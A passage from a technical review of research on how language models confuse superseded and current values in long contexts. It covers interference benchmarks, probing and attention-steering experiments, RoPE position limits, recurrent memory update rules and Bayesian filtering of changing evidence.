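Accuracy declined gradually only when the keys were mixed. When the stream gave all the values of one key before starting on the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of values, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. Models may have succeeded below that number because each key's current value was always the last entry in its block, so they could find it by position alone.

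In the main experiment, giving each of the 46 keys more values also made the stream longer, from 138 entries with 3 values per key to 18,400 with 400. Wang and Sun therefore ran another version with the stream length fixed, at either 125 or 350 values per key, and varied only the number of keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100 per cent accurate when it had to report two keys and less than 5 per cent accurate with all 46.

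The control shows that tracking many keys at once makes the task harder. Neither stream length nor the number of superseded values per key can explain that difference, because both were held constant. The control also suggests that a long list of superseded values does little harm by itself, since Maverick coped with at least 124 of them for each of two keys.

Longer values also made the task harder. With 20 values per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40 per cent when each value was made by joining ten words. Wang and Sun conclude that more values, more keys and longer values all use up a single limited capacity, comparable to human working memory. The curves' similar shapes fit this idea but don't establish it, because different causes can produce similar curves.

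The Interference Endurance Score, used to compare models, measures the area under a model's accuracy curve with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. Across 30 models, size predicted the score (p = 0.005), but the length of the context window did not (p = 0.886). A larger window lets a model take in more text but doesn't make it better at picking out the current value. Size and window length together explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores, so most of it came from other factors, such as training.

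### Whether early or recent values intrude

Chattaraj and Raj adapted the task to compare the two kinds of interference. They gave 39 models streams with 46 categories and 3 to 300 values per category. Questions about the first value in a category measured retroactive interference, and questions about the last value in the same streams measured proactive interference. Accuracy on first values was still 96 per cent with 50 values per category but fell to 25 per cent with 300. Accuracy on last values fell from 94 per cent with three values to 3 per cent with 300. Every model scored better overall on first values, the opposite of the usual human result.

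They attribute this to a primacy bias in transformers, where early text gains influence because every later token can attend to it. But they didn't measure attention, and the layout of the streams may also have contributed. The streams appear to open with one entry for each of the 46 categories, followed by the updates. If so, the first values are all in one block, while the last values are scattered among superseded ones and are harder to find.

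Behind these averages, the models differed widely. On last values, where the highest possible score was about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, Gemini 2.5 Pro 124, GPT-5 99 and the older reasoning model o1 only 22. A few results look odd, so single scores should be treated with some caution. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, got none of the first values right with three values per category but 76 per cent with 300. Results also varied from one random stream to another. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on last values was above 85 per cent in some sessions and below 5 per cent in others, so a smooth average curve can hide sudden drops in accuracy.

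Model size explained only 6 per cent of the variation in these scores, which seems to contradict PI-LLM's finding that size helps. But Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun restricted their regression to open models, so the PI-LLM finding is based on better data.

Findings also conflict on which superseded values come back as wrong answers. In Chattaraj and Raj's streams with three values per category, wrong answers to the last-value question had an average position of 0.12, where 0 is the start of the category's sequence and 1 is the end. The errors therefore leaned towards the start, and 14 per cent of them were the first value. With more values, the average moved towards 0.5, which random picking among superseded values would also produce.

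Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found the opposite. Their benchmark, CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory), includes a simple overwrite test. The prompt repeatedly assigns a new number to the same variable, with unrelated lines in between, and then asks for the current number. With two superseded values, as in the three-value streams, Qwen2.5-7B gave 54 stale answers, all of them the more recent of the two. With 64 superseded values, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 prompts, each time giving one of the two most recent superseded values.

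CICM has one changing variable, a single question and numbers as values, while the other test has 46 interleaved categories with words as values. Interleaving can't fully explain the difference in results, because Wang and Sun also interleaved 46 keys and still found that early errors came from just before the current value. The difference could also come from the possible block of first values or from the choice of models. The average model got 94 per cent of last values right with three values per category, so a few weak models may have made most of the errors. The tendency to return early values is therefore not a general property of language models.

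### Superseded values or sheer length

The overwrite test in CICM separates the effect of the number of superseded values from the effect of prompt length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell in the lower two rows is based on 100 prompts.

| Superseded values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91 | 85 | 70 |
| 8 | 51 | 45 | 38 |

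Longer prompts lowered accuracy only when they contained superseded values, and in those prompts each increase in length lowered it further. Of the 333 errors in this experiment, which also included prompts with four superseded values, 331 were stale answers. Larger models tolerated more updates but showed the same pattern. GPT-4o answered 86 per cent of prompts correctly when they contained 64 superseded values in 320 lines, compared with 100 per cent of equally long prompts without superseded values.

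Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, reached a different conclusion. Their models read a log of events that grant or withdraw a service's permission to use a resource, then had to approve or deny a request. Each combination of service and resource is a key. Guo and Guo independently varied the number of events on the queried key (3, 9 or 17), the number on other keys (8 or 40) and the total length of the log (64 or 256 lines). Routine entries filled the remaining lines.

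The logs came in pairs with the same events, except that the last two events on the queried key swapped places, so one version ended with a valid permission and the other with a withdrawal. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model leans more towards "deny" for a log where denial is correct than for one where approval is correct. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
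|---|---|---|
| Events on the queried key, from 3 to 17 | −0.015 | +0.007 |
| Events on other keys, from 8 to 40 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Total lines, from 64 to 256 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

The effect of the queried key's own events is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the data would allow a loss of up to about 0.07. To estimate the damage per line, Guo and Guo assumed that each line has a small chance of making the model lose track of the relevant events. The probability that it keeps track of them is then

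σ = exp(−Σ_j ε_j n_j)

where n_j is the number of lines of type j and ε_j is the damage done by each. For Qwen2.5-7B, ε was 0.022 for an event on another key, 0.002 for a routine entry and 0.006 for an event on the queried key, with a standard error of 0.007 on the last figure. Replacing 32 routine entries with events on other keys would multiply σ by exp(−32 × 0.020), or about 0.53. Guo and Guo had predicted that events on the queried key would do the most damage, and their own data refuted this.

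Qwen2.5-7B produced conflicting results on CICM and the access logs. In CICM, its accuracy averaged over the three lengths fell from 82 to 45 per cent as the number of superseded values rose from two to eight. In the access logs, a rise from two to sixteen made almost no difference. Since the model is the same and the ranges overlap, the task probably explains the difference.

Every superseded number in CICM is another possible wrong answer, whereas the access logs allow only approve or deny, and about half of the older events point to the correct one. The AUC also depends only on the order of the model's scores, so it would not change if extra events on the queried key made the model less certain by the same amount in both versions of a log. The model might still give stale answers more often to an open question, such as which event was the latest.

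The surrounding text also differs. In CICM the other lines are unrelated to the question, so the variable's own superseded values are the only ones a model is likely to confuse with the current value. The access logs always contain at least eight events on other keys, which a model can mistake for events on the queried key. Guo and Guo found evidence for this explanation when they removed the rest of the log and showed Qwen2.5-14B only the latest events on the queried key. The model was wrong in 2 to 6 per cent of cases with two events and in 18 to 31 per cent with four, even though the last event always decided the answer. Given the full log of 128 events, it was wrong in 42 to 50 per cent of cases, which is close to guessing, so more events on the queried key could hardly raise the error rate further.

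On this evidence, a few superseded values are enough to cause stale answers, even in a prompt of 20 lines. In a long log with many similar entries, updates to other keys cause more of the harm than the queried key's own superseded values. This is still interference, because an event on another key did several times as much harm as a routine entry. PI-LLM can't show how much each source contributes, because adding values to all 46 keys increases the superseded values of the queried key, the entries for other keys and the total length together. A more decisive test would use a log with many keys, require an open-ended value as the answer, and include cases in which the queried key has never changed.

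### Newer models on the simple task

Guo and colleagues also ran a harder version of the overwrite test on more recent models. Each of its 36 dialogues has 384 exchanges about matters such as meeting rooms or delivery routes. In the hardest condition, the tested item has 256 superseded identifiers before its current one, and a later message mentions one of the old identifiers, marked as obsolete. In a control condition, the updates go to a different record instead. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B could write one sentence of reasoning before answering, and the other models could reason at length.

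| Model | Correct | Stale | Correct in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 32 | 33 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 36 | 32 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 2 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 0 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 0 | 36 of 36 |

GPT-4o's results are the clearest evidence that superseded values of the same key can cause stale answers. The model read a similar number of updates in both conditions, but failed only when the updates were to the item it was asked about. The control also shows that updates to another key aren't always harmful. In the control, those updates went to one clearly different record, whereas the access logs contained many combinations of the same few services and resources.

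GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have solved this version of the task. That is a large change from PI-LLM, where reasoning before the answer mostly didn't help and some reasoning models ran out of output space at about 100 values per key. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show whether the newer models improved through better training or through longer reasoning. GPT-5 was also far from perfect in Chattaraj and Raj's streams, where 46 keys changed together, so success with one key doesn't carry over to many. Models newer than these still make mistakes in logs where each operation depends on the results of earlier ones.

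### Compressed models

People who run open-weight models on their own hardware often quantize them, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This usually lowers scores on general benchmarks only slightly. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested whether quantization makes small models more prone to interference. Each prompt repeatedly changed one attribute of a named subject, such as mood or occupation, and the model then had to give the latest value. Even the longest prompts had only a few hundred tokens. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent at an update count where the model was neither nearly perfect nor nearly always wrong.

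| Model | Updates | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 |

The loss of accuracy with 4-bit weights is statistically significant in all three models. With 8-bit weights it is smaller, and in Qwen2.5-7B it could be due to chance. Averaging over all the tests would obscure the loss. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.6 per cent overall with 16-bit weights and 96.5 per cent with 4-bit weights, because most of its tests involved too few updates to cause many errors. The loss appeared when the values were words, but not when they were numbers such as temperatures or page counts. Compression may blur the differences between related words, although the experiment doesn't show this directly. The experiment also used only one compression library, so other 4-bit methods might do less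 harm.

Without compression, Qwen2.5-7B remained at least 96 per cent accurate up to 32 updates, yet in CICM it reached only 51 per cent with eight superseded values in 20 lines. In the uncompressed prompts, the updates follow one another directly and the current value comes last, much as in Wang and Sun's streams without mixing, where accuracy also stayed high and then collapsed. These results also bear on the dispute about causes, since the number of superseded values is a poor predictor of difficulty unless one also knows what stands between them and the question.

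### Several topics in one stream

Real streams mix topics and don't arrive as key-value pairs. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2026) introduces StreamBench, a benchmark built from 15,354 news articles about 605 events, and tests seven models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. A model reads the articles from a seven-day period in chronological order and answers multiple-choice questions about the situation at a given time.

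News reports can conflict in two ways. Within a topic, older reports compete with newer ones. For example, many articles may give an outdated count of the people injured in a wildfire, while only a few give the latest count. Between topics, a model can use a figure from one fire in an answer about another. These conflicts correspond to interference from the same key and from other keys. However, each new value appears only once in PI-LLM, whereas news outlets repeat an old figure many times, so the superseded value can outnumber the current one.

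To test how much of the difficulty comes from this mixing, Lee and colleagues added short notes, drawn only from the articles, that listed the people, places, outcome and causes of each event. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points, so some of the errors must have come from trouble finding or sorting information that the models already had. But the notes also restated the important facts briefly, which could help even if the models were not confusing topics. Even with the notes, models had difficulty tracking the current state of people and organisations, so sorting the facts by event did not solve the problem of deciding which were still true.

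## Why a superseded value is chosen while the current one is still readable

Suppose a manager moves a launch from 12 May to 19 May, and a model still answers 12 May. The network may have lost the new date before it produced the answer, or it may have kept both dates and selected the wrong one. The psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew a similar distinction for human memory in 1966, between information that is available and information that a person can access. If the model lost the date, it needs better storage, but if it selected the wrong one, it needs less interference from the old date or a stronger signal about which date is current.

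Guo and colleagues examined the internal workings of models to decide between these explanations, mostly using the preference dialogues in CICM. In each of 1,200 dialogues, a user states and changes preferences about music, meals and ways of learning, then asks for one current preference. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 471 dialogues and gave a superseded value in 589, often one that the user had mentioned again shortly before the question.

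### What a linear probe can read

A network computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state in its last layer at the end of the prompt. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from such a state. In this case it had to predict the current preference from the 21 values used in the dialogues:

q(v | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_v

In this formula h is the hidden state, q is the probability that the probe gives to value v, and the probe learns W and b from labelled examples. Guo and colleagues tested the probe only on dialogues left out of its training. Where the model had given a superseded value, the probe gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. When they shuffled the labels before training, the figure was between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent.

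The model's output layer also rescales this state and multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens. In one dialogue, the user had switched from visual material to reading, and Qwen answered "visual". In a typical failure of this kind, the probe reads the current value from the same state that the output layer turns into the old one, so the state still contained the current value when the model answered.

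A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may learn to combine weak signals that no part of the network combines. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either, because the network may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

The probe results are also consistent with some loss of information about the current value. Adjusted for prompt length, the probability of the current value was about 7 percentage points lower on stale answers than on correct ones in both models. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, it was 32 points lower.

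### Where attention goes

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. For each head, Guo and colleagues measured how the attention at the end of the prompt was divided between old and current values:

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

A_old is the total attention weight on the preference's superseded values, and A_current is the weight on its current value. The current value is readable in both models, but ρ clearly differs between stale and correct answers only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 19.4 points higher on stale answers, with the largest difference in the late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B it was only 1.2 points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there may be no difference.

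Guo and colleagues call it "attention drift" when a model's attention prioritizes superseded values. They compared dialogues with a conflicting update to dialogues of the same length without one. In all five models that allowed a reliable comparison, the conflict shifted attention towards the old value, even when the model answered correctly. Some drift is therefore normal and doesn't by itself cause a stale answer.

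### Replacing components and removing heads

To find out what does cause the error, the researchers took 120 prompts from the overwrite test that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and built a twin for each that it answered correctly. The twin had the same numbers in the same places, but its earlier assignments used other variable names, so no old value competed for the variable in question. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed run and measured the recovery:

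R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Here g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. An R of 100 means full recovery, and a negative R means the copy made the error worse.

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
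| Key vectors of the superseded assignments | 49.2 |
| Key vector of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Key vectors of all assignments | 11.1 |
| Query vector at the end of the prompt | 11.2 |

In the failed run, the key vectors of the superseded assignments match a question about the variable. In the twin, those assignments belong to other variables, so their key vectors match the question less well. Copying the twin's key vectors into the failed run restores about half of the difference, so a large part of the error comes from how well the old entries match the question. The negative result for the current assignment is harder to explain. Its key vector in the failed run may indicate that it replaces an earlier value, which the twin's would not, but the experiment doesn't test this.

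Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, few enough to test one by one. Guo and colleagues used one set of examples to identify heads that promote superseded values, then removed those heads and tested the model on another set. This corrected 38.4 per cent of 73 stale answers. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent on average, though some random sets corrected almost 30 per cent.

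When the answer was stale, the two attention heads examined in detail read from the wrong place. In one of them, the current assignment's match score was 1.86 higher than its strongest rival's on correct answers and 6.31 lower on stale ones. The content that the head would have passed on from the current assignment was nearly the same in both cases. Replacing selected inputs to that head's key vectors recovered 75 per cent of the difference in the answer scores, compared with 6 per cent when the inputs were chosen at random.

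Copying a value and finding the latest one also seem to be partly separate abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the eight attention heads that most favoured the latest assignment were among the sixteen that did most of the copying when a variable had a single value.

### A repair at the update does not last

Guo and colleagues also tested when the error arises by asking the question at several earlier points in 121 failed dialogues with Pythia-160M. The model favoured the old value immediately after the update in 39 dialogues, and only after reading further text in the other 82.

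They then repaired the update itself by giving it the key vector from a matching dialogue that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 92.8 per cent of the failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7 per cent when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came first. Later text does not change the repaired entry, but it adds new entries that compete with it when the question is asked. An agent that gives the right date just after a correction can therefore give the wrong one later.

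The answer can also still be changed at the last hidden state. The researchers pushed this state in the direction that the probe found to separate the current value from its competitor. This reduced repetition of the original type of error by 39.5 points more than an equally strong push in a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 69.5 points more in Llama 3.1 8B. The same push in a middle layer had almost no effect. Choosing the direction required knowing the correct answer, so this was a test of the mechanism and not a way to fix the error.

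### Selection odds in a one-layer model

A simplified model with one attention layer shows how old values can win even when the current value has the highest score. Suppose the layer copies one of the values, each with a probability equal to its attention weight. If k superseded rivals all have the match score s and the current value has s + g, the softmax gives them weights proportional to e^s and e^(s + g). The factor e^s cancels, so among these values the probability of copying the current one is

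P(current) = e^g / (e^g + k)

| Lead of the current value, g | 1 rival | 4 rivals | 16 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 56% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If the current value's attention score is 1 higher than each old value's, it gets about 2.7 times as much attention as any one of them. But sixteen old values together still get 85 per cent of the attention. To keep a 90 per cent share against k old values, the current value needs a lead of ln(9k), which is about 2.2 for one old value and about 5 for sixteen. Each doubling of the number of old values adds 0.69 to the required lead.

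For a fixed lead, the current value's share falls almost linearly with the logarithm of k through the middle of its range. Accuracy in PI-LLM declined similarly, although other mechanisms could produce such a curve. In the top row of the table, the layer has no information about order, so it picks the latest of the k + 1 values only by chance.

If the scores of a key's current and superseded values stay the same, adding entries for other keys doesn't change the odds between them. The formula therefore explains how a key's own old values cause stale answers, but not why updates to other keys did more harm in Guo and Guo's access logs, where the network first had to tell many similar keys apart.

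Real networks also have many layers and do more than copy what they attend to. Guo and colleagues tried to predict Qwen2.5-7B's answers from two linear scores, one for whether a value belonged to the right preference and one for how recent it was. The two scores together predicted the answer correctly in 43.0 per cent of cases, while the first score alone did so in 79.2 per cent. The one-layer model shows how a network can choose a superseded value while the current one is still readable, but it is a poor basis for predicting a particular model's answers.

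### Rotary encoding does not guarantee recency

The current value could gain its lead from position, since it comes later than the values it replaces. Many transformers encode position with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. This method groups the numbers in each query and key vector into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match score between a question and an entry d tokens earlier then has the form

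s(d) = Σ_b w_b cos(d θ_b + ψ_b)

Here θ_b is the speed at which pair b rotates, and w_b and ψ_b depend on the content of the two vectors. A cosine rises and falls as the distance grows, so a shorter distance doesn't always produce a higher score.

Guo and colleagues give an example with a single pair that completes a rotation every ten tokens, with w = 1 and ψ = 0. If the current value is 1 token before the question and the old value is 5 tokens before it, their scores are 0.81 and −1, so the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Inserting five tokens before the question changes the distances to 6 and 10 and the scores to −0.81 and 1. The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of the old value, though the two values are still in the same order.

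Real heads combine many pairs that rotate at different speeds, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, proved that as the context grows, the probability that RoPE fails to favour a nearer position over a much farther one approaches 0.5, the same as for a random guess. Developers can slow the rotations by increasing a setting called the RoPE base, which helps the network tell different tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) explains that slowly rotating pairs behave predictably, but their scores barely change from one position to the next.

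Du and colleagues also report experiments in which adding heads and layers did not overcome these limits. A network may still track order in practice, even without a guarantee. A head may favour later entries at the distances that occur in a given prompt, and a network can learn other clues to order, such as the words "moved to".

Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, measured this on a task where each key receives two values and the later one is correct. They trained networks of about 1.1 million parameters on sequences with at most 32 keys. Without position encoding, ordinary attention scored 51 per cent on sequences like those used in training, about what picking one of the two values at random would give. With a position encoding called RoPE, it scored 99.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 89, 40 and 16 per cent with 128, 256 and 384 keys. RoPE thus let the network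 tell which value came later, but not on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. The last two scores are below 50 per cent, so the network must also have had trouble finding the right key.

### Redirecting attention

If stale answers come from poor selection, shifting attention to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues wrote a rule-based parser that finds the current and superseded values in a preference dialogue. They then added a number β to the current value's match scores in selected attention heads and subtracted β from the old values' scores. They did this only at the last token of the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. In those heads, the change multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones by e^{2β}, which is about 7.4 when β is 1.

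The adaptive version calculates β for each prompt, using the smallest value that reaches a target ratio, up to a limit of 8. The fixed version uses the same β for every prompt. For comparison, the researchers also gave the unmodified models a reminder, a message just before the question with the value the parser had found. The table shows percentage accuracy on 960 dialogues that they had not used to choose the heads and settings.

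| Model | Unmodified | Attention redirected | Reminder | Stale answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral 7B, adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B, adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
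| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

In every model, at least 98 per cent of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and shifting it towards the old values lowered accuracy. The test of Qwen2.5-14B used a fixed β and only eight heads, which the researchers chose by a different method, so its poor result doesn't show that larger models are harder to correct.

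A plain reminder worked better than redirecting attention in all the Qwen models and in Mistral, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Redirecting attention worked better in the Llama models and Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B still answered about a third of the questions wrong when the correct value came immediately before the question, so those errors are hard to attribute to a lost update.

The method is limited as a remedy because the parser has to find the correct answer before anyone can direct attention to it, and at that point a program could just return the answer. The parser also relies on a known list of values and the fixed phrasing of the test dialogues. In ordinary messages, working out which value is current is usually the hard part.

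### Running state or reassembly

Choosing between superseded and current values would matter less if a model kept an up-to-date internal record as it processed the text. Researchers have looked for such a record using stories about objects in boxes.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, removes them and moves them around. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, probes on CodeLlama 13B predicted with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box named in that sentence, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30 per cent, where guessing would give about 12 per cent. The model had worked out the contents of the named box, but the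 probes found no sign of a complete record of all seven.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant changes in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. If it had replayed the changes layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they were not.

With this method, the model marks an object when it leaves a box, and the mark makes the object less likely to appear in answers about any box. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that models would fail in situations that the original test didn't include. One text places a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat. CodeLlama 13B wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84 per cent of such cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49 per cent. When a text removed an object and later put it in another box, CodeLlama left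 it out in 62 per cent of cases and Llama in 1 per cent.

Erasing the mark restored the hat to CodeLlama's answer in 66 per cent of its failures with the pointless removal. It corrected only 24 per cent of the failures where the object had been put back, probably because the model must also determine which instruction came last.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar strategy for swaps. In their example, Box R starts with a rabbit and Box S with a sock. The text then swaps the two, and the model must say what Box R contains. By copying hidden states between runs, they found that the information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, and that the swap changed which of the original entries the model looked up. A model with a running record would instead have linked the sock to Box R as soon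 as it read about the swap.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 34 per cent for 38 random heads and 100 per cent for the full model. Llama models used the same general strategy but differed in the details of how their heads matched boxes to objects. The texts contained at most one extra, irrelevant swap, so the results don't show how well the process works when the same box changes twenty times.

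Training can produce something closer to a running state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to report the order of three or five objects after every step in a series of 100 rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, which handles eight steps in three rounds instead of one step at a time. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and used a similar procedure for the rest. Accuracy dropped steeply once the series became longer than those in training. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

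The box experiments suggest that without such training, models mostly reassemble the state when asked about it, so every superseded entry can interfere again with each question. None of these experiments let the models write out intermediate results, which would have given them an explicit statement of the current state to use when processing later tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out these results helps because the model then has to maintain its internal marks over shorter stretches of text.

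### Overwriting in recurrent models

Recurrent models, including those with linear attention, can't go back to the original entries, so whatever they don't update as they read remains as it was. In the simplest form of linear attention, the update only adds:

W_new = W_old + v kᵀ

Suppose the network stores v₁ for 12 May and then v₂ for 19 May under the same key vector k, which has length 1. A lookup with k returns v₁ + v₂. An ordinary transformer would still have two separate entries to choose from, but nothing in this sum indicates which date was stored second. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) states that the additive rule "cannot correct a stored value".

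One solution is a gate, which multiplies the old memory by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write. The lookup then returns αv₁ + v₂. If α is 0.9, about 11 per cent of the old date's original strength remains after 21 writes. But this gate fades everything equally, including a venue address that someone mentioned only once and is still correct.

The delta rule is more selective, because it leaves associations whose key vectors are at right angles to k unaffected. After its write, the lookup gives (1 − β)v₁ + βv₂, so with a write strength β of 0.9, a tenth of the old date remains. Gated DeltaNet combines the two methods, and the lookup then gives α(1 − β)v₁ + βv₂. In Kimi Delta Attention, each channel of the key vector fades at its own rate, but a single number still controls both erasing and writing, as *KDA+* (2026) points out. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces separate gates for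 erasing and writing.

Ghriss and Chakraborty tested these rules on their task with two values per key. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers for four networks that have the same memory size and differ only in the update rule.

| Update rule | As in training | 128 keys | 256 keys | 384 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 52.1 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 43.6 |
| Additive with a gate | 99.1 | 66.2 | 19.3 | 7.4 |
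| Delta rule | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Delta rule with a gate | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 85.9 |

The additive network did about as well as choosing randomly between the two values. Adding a gate solved the problem for short sequences but failed on long ones, as one would expect if the gate also weakened current values. The delta rule still worked with twelve times as many keys as in training. Adding a gate to the delta rule lowered average accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent on another test, in which no value was ever replaced. These tiny networks were trained for one task, so they show what an update rule makes possible, not how a full language model would behave.

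Memory size also matters. With 384 keys, the original DeltaNet scored 17 per cent when its memory held 8,192 numbers and 57 per cent in a larger network whose memory held 65,536.

Tracking a series of rearrangements, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, is harder than replacing a value because each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) showed that a linear recurrent model can learn to track them with a single layer if the matrix that updates its memory depends on the input.

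Even the delta rule erases only at the address where it writes. Suppose the messages giving the launch date as 12 May and then 19 May produce key vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5. A full-strength write for the second message leaves 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂ at the first address, so a question worded like the first message would still return mostly the old date. The network might store the 2 May booking deadline at a different address. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) lets the network erase at one address and write at another, but it would still have to learn that a message about the launch date makes the old deadline wrong.

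## Recency bias and primacy bias

In the launch example, believing the latest message gives the right date after step 3 and the wrong one after step 4. Favouring recent items is therefore recency bias only if they get more weight than they deserve. Primacy bias is giving too much weight to the earliest items.

### When order should matter

When each valid update replaces the previous value, as with the launch date, only the last valid update counts.

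If pieces of evidence concern something that doesn't change, their order should make no difference. Suppose an agent has to work out whether a customer paid a deposit last month, and starts at even odds. Three independent records each double the odds that the customer paid, and a fourth halves them. The odds are then 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, in whatever order the records arrive.

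The logarithm of the odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), turns this multiplication into addition, so each supporting record adds ln 2 and the contrary record subtracts ln 2. A reader might instead halve its accumulated log-odds before adding each new record. If the contrary record comes last, the running total in units of ln 2 is then 1, 1.5, 1.75 and −0.125, which gives a final probability of 48 per cent. If the contrary record comes first, the total is −1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625, which gives 76 per cent.

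If the fact itself can change, older evidence should count for less. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a meeting room is free, and between one report and the next the room switches between free and occupied with probability H, called the hazard rate. Before using a new report, the agent should adjust its old belief p for a possible switch:

p′ = (1 − H) p + H (1 − p)

It then multiplies the resulting odds by the strength of the new evidence. This is the belief-state update from the first section, applied to just two states. A method that alternates these two steps, prediction and update, is called a Bayesian filter. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* writes them in log-odds as

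L_n = ψ(L_{n−1}, H) + LLR_n

Here LLR_n is the logarithm of the factor by which the new report changes the odds, and ψ is the old belief after the prediction step. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* gives ψ in full:

ψ(L, H) = L + ln((1 − H)/H + e^(−L)) − ln((1 − H)/H + e^L)

As H approaches 0, ψ approaches L and nothing is lost. When H is 0.5, ψ is 0, so only the latest report counts. The table shows the rule applied to three reports that double the odds and one that halves them.

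| Reader | Contrary report last | Contrary report first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if the fact never changes | 80% | 80% |
| Correct if H = 0.1 | 63% | 79% |
| Correct if H = 0.25 | 46% | 75% |
| Correct if H = 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Halves its log-odds each time | 48% | 76% |

The reader that halves its log-odds is badly wrong about the deposit but almost right about a room that switches a quarter of the time, so a test for recency bias has to specify how fast the world changes.

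This affects how to read an experiment by Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*. Small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families predicted the next roll of a biased die, or the next number from a bell curve, over 100 observations. Halfway through, the die began to favour another face, or the mean of the curve moved from 2 to −2. The researchers compared the predictions with a filter that weakens its old belief before each update:

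p′(θ) ∝ p(θ)^γ

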